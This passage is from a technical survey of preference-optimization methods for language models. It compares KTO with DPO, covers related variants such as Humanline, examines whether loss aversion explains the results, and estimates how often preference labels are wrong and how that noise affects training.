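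Now let r be −60. A value this low is plausible because log-ratios add up over tokens. A 300-token response reaches it if each token becomes about 18% less probable on average. The scaled distance is 0.1 × (−60 − 2) = −6.2, the value is 0.002, and the weight falls to 0.002, 121 times smaller than before. If DPO trains on a pair in which this response is preferred and the other has a log-ratio of 2, the scaled margin is also −6.2, but DPO's weight is 0.998, almost its maximum.

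| r of the desirable response (z0 = 2) | β(r − z0) | KTO loss | KTO weight | DPO weight at the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | −6.2 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −18 | −2.0 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.426 | 0.244 | 0.426 |
| 22 | 2.0 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.119 |

KTO's weight is DPO's weight multiplied by σ(β(r − z0)). For a response far above the reference point, this factor is close to 1, so both methods stop training on what the model has already learned. Far below, the factor is close to 0, and so is KTO's weight. The methods differ because DPO takes the logarithm of σ, which falls without limit, while KTO uses σ itself. If the model gives a desirable response almost no probability, its KTO loss is nearly 1, and a small improvement hardly changes that. The same is true of an undesirable response far above the reference point.

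This saturation can help when the label is wrong. Suppose someone accidentally clicked thumbs-up on an insulting reply, and thousands of other examples have taught the model not to insult people. KTO gives the mistaken click almost no weight, whereas DPO would give a large weight to a pair with the same error. However, this protection develops only during training. At the start, every r is zero and so is z0, so every example gets the full weight of 0.25, whether its label is right or wrong. With β = 0.1, the weight halves only when r is about 18 nats from the reference point.

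KTO also gives little weight to correct examples that are hard to learn. For example, a dataset might contain a terse, correct proof when most of its desirable answers are long and chatty. Training on the other answers may push the proof's log-ratio down to −60 too. Because the loss depends only on the log-ratio, the reference point and the label, the proof then gets the same tiny weight as the insult. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. With β = 0.01, the proof's weight rises to 0.227 and its gradient, which includes the factor β, becomes 11 times larger, but so does the gradient of a mislabelled example with the same log-ratio.

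A version of this problem arose in *LaneRoPE*. Its change to the model's architecture slightly lowered the probability of ordinary text, especially in a small 1.5-billion-parameter model. Desirable responses could therefore start out less probable than under the reference model, and a symmetric saturating curve might then give them no useful gradient. *LaneRoPE* replaced the logistic function with an asymmetric one.

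*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) keeps the single labels but drops the saturation. It shifts all implicit rewards by the same amount, then trains them to classify responses as good or bad with the ordinary logistic loss. For any pair, the two single-response losses add up to at least the DPO loss, whatever the shift, because the shift cancels in the margin. In the earlier pair with implicit rewards of 0.8 and −1.2, they add up to 0.634 without a shift, against a DPO loss of 0.127. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) favours this loss over KTO's because its gradients stay informative across examples. However, this loss also brings back DPO's strong reaction to a wrong label.

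### Choosing the two weights

Feedback from real users is often lopsided, and without a correction the larger class would dominate training. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5.

For 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, one can set λ_U to 1 and λ_D anywhere from 10 to 15. This range was found by trial. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on several human-feedback datasets, whichever class was smaller, and an even ratio worked best on UltraFeedback.

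The rule gives gains more weight than losses. With equal classes, a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 would give a ratio of 0.44, far below the recommended range. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. They expect that a ratio below 1 may work better where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

Later work has mostly stayed near these settings. *Bathys* (2026) trains a search agent with β = 0.1 and equal weights, marking a whole search as desirable if it is complete and the retrieved evidence supports the answer. *LaneRoPE* gives desirable examples a weight of 1 and undesirable examples a weight of 0.7. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, apply a KTO-style loss to control tasks, where stretches of behaviour are marked as safe or unsafe.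 They also set the weights from the class counts, but leave the target ratio as a parameter to tune.

### Reasoning steps and diffusion models

A single mark for a long calculation doesn't show which steps were wrong. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a mark for each step. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and a 70-billion-parameter language model judges whether each step is correct. The loss is the KTO loss for the whole solution plus a KTO loss for the steps, which have their own log-ratios, reference point, β and weights. If a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, training raises the probability of the whole solution but lowers that of the faulty step. Lin and colleagues repeat the cycle with the updated model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the trained model solved 63.2%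 at the first attempt, compared with 53.4% for a baseline trained only on final answers. The baseline lacked the information in the step marks, so the gain is not evidence for the KTO curve in particular.

Diffusion language models fill in masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, and calculating the exact probability of a response takes too much computation. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each log-probability with a lower bound estimated by random sampling. The implicit reward becomes the difference between the trained model's bound and the reference model's. The reference point is the average reward of the batch, again without a gradient. Using this average avoids the extra computation on mismatched pairs and keeps most examples near the steep middle of the curve. The average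 also includes the rewards of the deliberately chosen good and bad responses that Ethayarajh and colleagues had avoided, so the reference point depends on how many of each are in the batch.

Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. An automatic judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another, adjusted for ties. When the researchers removed part of the data, the results depended more on the desirable examples than on the undesirable ones.

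## Whether loss aversion explains the results

KTO did better than DPO in the experiments that introduced it, but loss aversion can't explain most of that success, because the standard version of KTO weights good and bad responses equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues do suggest that losses of this kind work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making, of which loss aversion is the best known.

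### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7 to 30 billion) on a mixture of three feedback datasets. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answers beat the good answers in the dataset. KTO and DPO did about equally well when the models had already been fine-tuned on good answers. Without that fine-tuning, KTO was significantly better on the 7-billion and 30-billion Llama models, and the two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia. Skipping it also made DPO models ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO models' responses stayed at about their earlier length.

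The best-known result comes from Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for one pass over UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO and 39.0% for the model before preference training. KTO also led by 8.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, KTO scored lower than DPO, with 31.2 against 36.5.

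Every GSM8K score in this experiment is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the test used 200 problems rather than the full 1,319. The standard error of a difference between two models would then be about 5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 13.5 points, but it could easily produce one of 3 or 4.

Splitting each pair gives KTO two examples where DPO has one, so Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained KTO on only one response from each pair. Its GSM8K score fell to 50.0%, still well above DPO's. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the training data. KTO's win rate against the dataset's answers was then 63%, compared with 65% on all the data and 60% for DPO, each with a margin of error of almost 4 points. They also discarded 90% of the desirable responses in a test on Llama-7B, raising λ_D to 13.33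 to compensate, and KTO still beat DPO.

Human raters found a larger difference between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. In 214 comparisons per method, they preferred KTO's answers over those in the dataset 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time. GPT-4's figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that Bradley-Terry doesn't account for how good the two responses are in absolute terms, and this affects their value to a person whose reference point is fixed. The mathematics is correct, but it is a doubtful explanation of the experiment because KTO learned from split pairs, whose labels didn't contain information about absolute quality either.

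### Removing one part at a time

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated the Zephyr experiment with altered versions of the loss:

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with z0 fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a concave curve, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Fixing z0 at zero tests whether the moving reference point matters. This lowers the score by about 4 points on each benchmark, but on GSM8K a drop that small could be due to chance.

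The concave curve tests saturation because it gives KTO the same weighting as DPO. With this change, KTO loses most of its lead on GSM8K and all of it on BBH. Performance on BBH collapses with the straight line, which removes saturation on both sides, so every example keeps its full weight no matter how far training has moved it.

Saturation corresponds to diminishing sensitivity in prospect theory, where each additional dollar has a smaller effect, and not to loss aversion. The concave curve is more loss-averse than the standard KTO curve because it is steeper for losses than for gains, while the standard curve is symmetric. The concave curve did worse, but it also lacks saturation for losses, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of loss aversion from that of saturation.

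### The weights for good and bad responses

Only the sweep over λ_D changes the loss-aversion setting and nothing else. With λ_U held at 1 and equal numbers of good and bad responses, the results were:

| λ_D | Weight of bad relative to good | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
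| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

The relative weight in the first row is the closest to the human coefficient of 2.25. That row's BBH score is the lowest in the table, almost 16 points below the model's score before preference training. Equal weights did best on both GSM8K and BBH. The order is different on HumanEval, a programming test, but those scores span only 2.5 points. Performance does not peak at a relative weight above 1, as it should if loss aversion were the source of KTO's advantage.

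Even this sweep is an imperfect test, because λ_D and λ_U depend on the label, not on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention a version with a higher λ_D below the reference point but leave it to future work. So the experiments are evidence against giving bad responses extra weight, but they don't test loss aversion in the original sense.

The recommended weights count gains more heavily than losses, the reverse of human loss aversion. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the main KTO evaluation used equal weights. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), which trains models with both DPO and KTO, also uses equal weights.

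### When the labels contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues also have a theoretical argument for KTO, about a prompt with only two possible responses. A share p of the labels favours A, with p above one half, and the rest favour B. The DPO loss is lowest when the margin equals log(p/(1 − p)), which means that

π(A)/π(B) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) × π_ref(A)/π_ref(B).

DPO therefore multiplies the relative probability of A by a fixed factor. If the reference model favours B by more than that factor, the trained model still writes B more often, even though the majority prefers A. But KTO with equal weights always moves the model towards A.

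With a 60% majority and β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58, so DPO's optimum favours B only if the reference model favours B by more than 58 to 1. Ratios between responses of different lengths are often larger than this, because they compare the probabilities of whole responses. A ratio of 58 is about 4 nats, or 0.04 nats per token over a hundred tokens.

The formula does not depend on where the disagreement came from, although Ethayarajh and colleagues present the theorem as a reason to expect KTO to cope better with noisy and inconsistent feedback. Suppose there is no noise, the true reward gap is exactly log 1.5 (about 0.4), and developers use RLHF with a perfect reward model. The best model under the KL penalty gives A and B the same probabilities as before. B keeps some probability because the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model, and the reward gap is too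 small to justify a larger move. Noise matters only indirectly, by bringing the vote closer to even and so shrinking the apparent gap. The factor also depends heavily on β. It is 2.25 at β = 0.5 and about 3,300 at β = 0.05.

The theorem describes the end of training for DPO but, in the revised version of the paper, the direction of an update for KTO. DPO also moves towards A at the start of training, but it stops at the margin that matches the vote, while KTO's push towards A weakens but never reverses, even if the majority is 51%. This helps when the minority labels are mistakes, but when they come from people with different tastes, training steadily removes the answer those people wanted. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

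The guarantee for KTO also requires equal weights. With λ_U = 2.25, λ_D = 1 and again a 60% majority for A, the bad marks on A, from 40% of the labels, count for 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9. This is more than the 0.6 from its good marks, so the loss pushes A down. It pushes B down harder, because B's bad marks count for 1.35 and its good marks for only 0.4. But with only two responses, one can lose probability only if the other gains it, and a given shift changes the log-probability of the rarer response more. At the start of training, KTO therefore moves towards B, the minority response, whenever the reference model favours B by more than 3.2 to 1. With loss aversion at the human level, the guarantee fails for KTO in milder conditions than those in which DPO's optimum goes wrong. A majority above 69% would restore the guarantee.

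### Later comparisons on ordinary data

KTO shows no consistent advantage in comparisons from 2025 and 2026. The comparison most favourable to it is in *Bathys* (November 2026), which trained search agents with 9 and 27 billion parameters. KTO produced a stronger and more stable model than DPO from the same pool of recorded searches. However, KTO learned from individually labelled searches, while DPO learned from pairs built from them. *Bathys* describes this as a comparison of two training recipes, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss.

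A more controlled test comes from Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, who trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K with the same code, data and learning rate for both methods:

| Parameters | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 billion | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 80.2 |

In a separate test at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs per method, KTO averaged 50.5% and DPO 49.8%, not a significant difference (p = 0.62). Scores varied by about 2 points between runs of the same method, so the test could have missed a real gap of 2 or 3 points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of 13.5. The models of this size differed by at most 0.2 points on a harder mathematics test and on general reasoning. DPO's lead at 7 billion parameters is harder to judge because a software fault made repeated runs identical,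 which left Li with no usable estimate of how much those scores vary.

The low scores at 3 billion parameters have little to do with arithmetic. The untrained model of that size scored 62.9% when answers in any format were accepted and 10.7% when the prescribed format was required. Formatting can therefore change GSM8K scores a great deal. Ethayarajh and colleagues report a single exact-match score for each version of Zephyr, and some of KTO's 13.5 points may have come from better formatting.

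The learning rate Li used for both methods may have been too low for KTO, since Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's. But their original experiments also used DPO's default rate for both methods, and KTO still did better.

DPO scored higher than KTO in *Humanline*, even though Ethayarajh, who led the work on KTO, co-wrote the paper. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and doubled KTO's batch size so that both methods took the same number of steps. An automatic judge compared the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for length. DPO won 18.1% of these comparisons and KTO 17.4%, a difference well within the error of about 1.4 points. When the model generated fresh training responses as it learned, DPO won 25.0% and KTO 22.5%. In these runs, KTO weighted gains slightly more than losses (λ_D = 1.1, λ_U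 = 1).

None of these comparisons added wrong labels on purpose, which is where saturation should matter most.

### Humanline: distorted probabilities

*Humanline* adds the part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out, the way people distort probabilities. In the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted, a person treats a probability a as if it were

a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ = 1, the weights equal the probabilities. Their median student had a γ of 0.61 for gains, which gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055 and a 50% chance a weight of 0.42. When a gamble has several prizes, the formula is applied to the probability of winning at least a given amount. The weight of a prize is the result for winning at least that prize minus the result for winning more. This gives extreme outcomes more weight and middling ones less. For example, if a gamble pays $100 with probability 20%, $50 with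 probability 60%, and otherwise nothing, the $100 prize gets a weight of 0.26 and the $50 prize only 0.35.

Liu and colleagues apply this to text by treating a response's log-ratio as the outcome. They argue that people judge a model by a distorted impression of how often it would write each response, and that training should use responses in those distorted proportions. Fresh samples from the model come closer to these proportions than an old dataset does, which in their view helps explain why training on fresh samples (online) usually beats training on a fixed dataset (offline).

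Their most striking claim is that the clipping in PPO and GRPO already reproduces the human distortion. The argument starts from rejection sampling, a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. A token drawn from the reference model is discarded if

π(token)/π_ref(token) < M × B,

where M is an upper bound on the ratio and B is a random number between 0 and 1. If B is uniform, the surviving tokens follow the trained model's own probabilities. To imitate human perception, B instead follows a Beta distribution with parameters γ and 1, which makes small values more common.

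PPO's clipping uses fixed limits on the ratio, with no random number. To get from human-like sampling to clipping, Liu and colleagues allow B any two Beta parameters and let both grow without bound, until B always takes the same value. But γ is between 0 and 1 for most people, and the parameter that replaces it goes to infinity in this limit. The theorem therefore shows that clipping and human-like sampling belong to the same broad family, but not that clipping is human-like. Clipping is still adequately explained by the reason PPO's designers introduced it, which was to keep training stable.

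The practical proposal consists of two changes that work with DPO, KTO or GRPO:

- *Syncing.* Every k steps, just before an update, training copies the current model into the reference model. The reference model then stays slightly behind the trained model, and the implicit reward measures only recent changes.
- *Clipping.* Before computing the loss, training limits each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5, so its probability ratio stays between 0.22 and 4.48. Tokens beyond the limits have no effect on the update.

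With these changes and k = 1, offline training of the Llama model caught up with online training. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with both changes | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |

For GRPO, the new offline version took less than a sixth of the time of online training. However, correcting for length makes a large difference to KTO's results. Without the correction, its win rate rose only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for online training, because the two changes also made its answers about 15% shorter.

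The choice of data also matters. Liu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with DPO and both changes. It reached 67.5% when trained on responses from a smaller Gemma model but only 56.3% when trained on responses from Llama, compared with 66.5% for online training. On mathematics, a small Qwen model trained with the modified GRPO solved 59.3% of test problems, equal to the fully online result, even though it generated new data 64 times less often than usual. In these math runs, syncing at every step made training collapse, and k had to be between 12 and 24.

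These results are useful for engineering but are weak evidence about human perception. Most of the improvement came from syncing, which does not involve the probability formula. The random sampling rule, which can represent human-like distortion, did no better than fixed clipping and was less stable. The method also helps on mathematics, where a program checks the answer, so human perception of probability does not affect the score. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter there because the reasoning is written in human language. A simpler explanation is that syncing and clipping both keep the model from learning too much from text it would rarely write.

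Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of text as they distort the probabilities of monetary outcomes. They list this assumption among the limitations, and say that inferring such biases over so many possible outputs is intractable.

### Loss aversion in people

The evidence on money is much better. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean coefficient was 1.96 (95% interval 1.82 to 2.10), slightly below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25.

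Earlier meta-analyses gave lower figures. According to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), the average was 1.31 in one covering 17 studies of financial lotteries, and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, in another covering 33 studies of consumers' brand choices. All these averages are above 1, but the lowest comes from the lottery studies, which are the closest to the original experiment.

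The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains do. Field results are mixed. The Behavioral Scientist's *Loss aversion* reports that presenting a bonus as something workers could lose raised productivity by about 1% at one factory, and that a similar scheme for teachers worked in one school year but not the next.

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) also cites a study in seven European countries in which people avoided risk more in a health scenario than in an equivalent one about a bomb. If the subject of a decision alone can change people's attitude to risk, there is little reason to expect a loss-aversion coefficient measured with coin tosses to hold for chatbot answers.

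Many preference labels come from language models, including those in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind KTO's GSM8K result. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models chose between gambles, and their loss-aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found values near 1 for Qwen3 reasoning models. A model's choices between gambles may not predict how it rates text, but these results don't support building a coefficient of 2.25 into a loss function for model-written labels.

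No one appears to have measured loss aversion for text. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value curve for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and they leave the right curve as an open question. One could adapt the coin toss by giving a person an adequate answer and offering to exchange it for an even chance of a better or a worse one. The experimenter knows when a possible gain and loss of money are equal, but for text would first need a scale of quality on which the better answer is as far above the adequate one as the worse answer is below it. That scale could not come from the same choices used to measure loss aversion.

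## How many preference labels are wrong, and in what ways

KTO's saturating loss and methods that correct or discard labels are most useful when some labels are wrong, and how much they can help depends on how many are. Published estimates of the share of wrong labels run from about 1% to 60%, and much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error.

### Kinds of error

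Chowdhury and colleagues make the simplest assumption, that every label is flipped with the same probability ε. With ε = 0.1, about ten labels in a hundred are wrong, and easy pairs are mislabeled as often as hard ones.

Errors can also favour one kind of response, such as long answers or the outputs of a particular model. Suppose a model takes part in 100 comparisons and should win 50. If the judge reverses a fifth of its losses and none of its wins, it is recorded as winning 60. Ten random flips would have left the count near 50, but these ten wrong labels train a new model to copy the favoured model's style.

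One-sided bias is a kind of instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of an error varies with the prompt, the responses or the annotator. For instance, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, expect more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) relates the probability of a flipped label to features such as length.

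Near-ties are different, because they have no correct label. If two responses are equally good and the form offers no tie, the annotator has to pick one arbitrarily, and reversing the label would correct nothing. The same person may also answer the same question differently on another day. Some people have no opinion and answer anyway, while others form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention, so both of their answers may be sincere. (Deliberate tampering need not follow any of these patterns.)

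### Comparing annotators with each other

The cheapest way to estimate the error rate is to have two annotators label the same pairs. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for summaries of Reddit posts in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, comparing labels from human annotators, two language models and the original dataset. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, which they interpreted as 25% to 45% noise.

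That reading treats the rate of disagreement as the rate of error, but when two annotators disagree about a pair with a correct answer, only one of them is wrong. If both err independently at rate ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so 76% agreement implies an error rate of 14% and 57% implies 31%. This calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, although two people may simply want different things from a summary. It can also miss errors, because two annotators who are both misled by a confident tone will agree.

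*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects earlier estimates of preference noise, including 19% to 37% for crowd workers and 21% to 27% for reward models judging Reddit summaries. The 27% appears to come from SLiC's ranker, which agreed with 73.2% of held-out human labels. Gao and colleagues treat the disagreements as the ranker's errors, but some of them could equally be errors in the human labels.

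Companies often check annotators against an expert. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works badly for preferences. If 60% of careful people prefer response A in a pair, a careful annotator and a careful expert, each drawn from that population, choose the same response 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while an annotator who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. On three of the paper's four datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked pairs per annotator to tell careful annotators from careless ones.

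One proposal is to show annotators some pairs twice. Someone who answers at random repeats their first answer half the time, while an attentive person nearly always does, whatever other people prefer. Differences in taste are therefore not counted as errors, but an attentive person is still penalised for changing their answer when two responses seem almost equally good. The test also misses consistent mistakes. Someone who always picks the longer answer passes, as does someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developers meant something else.

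### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. People rated chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on scales up to 100. The researchers matched similar prompts that the same person had rated and counted a gap of at least 15 points between ratings as a contradiction.

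In PRISM, 136 of 683 matched pairs (20%) contained contradictions, as did 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator's share of contradictory pairs was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. PRISM's median can exceed its overall rate by this much only if annotators with few matched pairs were much less consistent than those with many.

Some contradictions are hard to justify, such as one person rating the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 contradictions in PRISM that involved identical text. They classified 25 as answers given without a real opinion and 14 as opinions formed on the spot.

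The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, though. In four of its seven pairs of prompts, one prompt really was more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points between their ratings could be right. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Neither dataset shows how often people reverse a choice between two responses. A person whose ratings of a response drift from 50 to 100 may still choose it over the same alternative every time. The findings suggest that unstable judgements might not average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close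 to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### Letting a model flag the errors

A trained model can check far more labels than people can. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags the label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one.

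| Dataset | Source of the labels | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues study rewards for single responses, so each of their examples is one response with its own label. The 38.97% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, therefore does not mean that annotators reversed 39% of its comparisons. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training comparisons, half the number of examples in the table, which suggests that Pan and colleagues split each comparison into two examples.

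Splitting pairs into single labelled responses creates apparent errors, because the better of two poor answers is labelled good and the worse of two excellent ones is labelled bad. The same can happen in KTO's split pairs. A classifier that reads one response at a time may contradict both labels even though both comparisons were right. If single responses contained no information about their labels, the classifier would contradict about half of them, and the figure for SHP is close to that. The three datasets with low rates come with a numerical score for each response, which Pan and colleagues converted into a high or low label. The gap between 6% and 39% may therefore be due as much to the form of the data as to how careful the annotators were.

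In *PLC-DPO*, an independent reward model disagreed with the recorded label on 22.9% of 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, nearly four times the share that Cleanlab flagged in the same dataset. Some of these disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes.

*PLC-DPO* also tests detection by deliberately flipping 20% of the labels. Its method gave a flipped pair a higher flip score than an unmodified pair about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Flagging can miss a bias that many labels share, because a classifier trained on those labels learns the bias and may flag the correct exceptions.

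### Labels that contradict a known reward

In robot control, human preference labels can be checked against a programmed reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this for two datasets in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other.

Yang and colleagues call these labels exceptionally noisy, but carelessness alone would only bring the share that disagree with the reward to 50%, the rate for coin flips. Unless the excess over 50% is due to chance, people were judging partly by something the reward leaves out, perhaps how smooth the movement looked. The labels may then accurately record what people preferred and still be poor evidence about the reward.

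Training results don't establish how many of these labels are wrong. Two of the three methods trained on them scored between 70 and 89 on the pen tasks, while the third scored below 15. In a separate test on a simulated four-legged robot, artificially flipping close to 50% of the labels lowered the performance of both methods tested. Imitation may partly explain the better results on the pen tasks, since the method of Yang and colleagues also learned there by copying recorded movements.

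### Disagreement without error

Even when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, many look wrong because they favor the lower-scoring response. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used the Bradley-Terry formula to draw labels for 300,000 comparisons. The lower-scoring response won 33.6% of the time. All the responses came from one small model, so many pairs had similar scores. Under the formula, the higher-scoring response has a 66.4% chance of winning when the score gap is about 0.7.

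Labels that disagree with the majority keep the margin finite under the logistic loss, because the margin settles where the predicted probability matches the share of votes. Deleting these labels as errors would make the vote look unanimous and leave DPO's margin without a limit.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove how little a single label reveals about whether it has been flipped. Suppose someone knows the true margin of every pair and also knows that half of the labels are reversed. The best possible guess about any one label is still wrong with probability

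1 / (1 + exp(|margin|)).

This is 27% at a margin of 1, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4. It would average about a third on the simulated comparisons above, because the formula also gives the chance that the lower-scoring response wins. Finding every flip in a large dataset takes far wider margins. For 60,000 labels, a margin somewhat above log 60,000, or 11, on every pair would be enough, but preferences would then have to be nearly unanimous on every pair. With one label per pair, any estimate of the error rate therefore depends on an assumption about how much honest disagreement to expect.

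### What rising noise does to training

Experimenters can avoid having to detect label errors by adding the errors themselves. Gao and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and produced labels with error rates from 5% to 50%. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on these labels with ordinary DPO, for summarization and for dialogue, and measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's text higher than the starting model's.

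Each additional ten percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half the time, but training on completely random labels made the model worse. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results significantly worse.

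Gao and colleagues tried random flips, Bradley-Terry choices with adjustable randomness, and random errors in the judge's scores. At equal rates, all three did similar harm. Bradley-Terry labels can do harm even though they are the kind that the logistic loss assumes, because adding randomness weakens the preferences. To produce 40% contrary labels on the summaries, the researchers had to divide every score gap by 3.9, compared with 0.9 for 20%, so a gap of 2 gave log-odds of 0.5 instead of 2.2. Even if DPO fits these weaker preferences correctly, it can move less far from the reference model. None of the three kinds of noise systematically favours one type of response, so the result does not show that one-sided bias is equally harmful.

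Later experiments show the same pattern. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports DPO's win rates against the starting model with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. Across four settings, flipping the first 20% lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 points, and flipping the next 20% lowered it by another 8 to 11. In the best setting, it fell from 85.4% to 80.4% and then to 69.8%. These percentages count only the flips the researchers added, not labels that were already wrong. If 20% were already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels would bring the total to 32%, and flipping a random 40% would bring it to 44%.

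Luo and colleagues also found that DPO's quality fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30% in fine-tuning tests. *When Human Preferences Flip* made the chance of a flip depend on the example. As flips increased, every existing method tested became much worse at telling preferred from dispreferred responses, and DPO and SimPO declined most.

Reward models are also vulnerable to wrong labels. Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and trained small reward models on the result. Models trained the ordinary way explained 64% of the variance in the clean test labels, while models trained with the researchers' own method, which leaves out suspect examples, explained 77%. This gap is only indirect evidence of harm from the flipped labels, because their method might also do better on clean data.

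### Whether more data makes up for it

More labels can offset random flips, but the number needed rises steeply with the flip rate. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but some labels are flipped at random. A majority vote needs about 13 times as many labels at a 40% flip rate as at 20% to identify A as the preferred option equally reliably.

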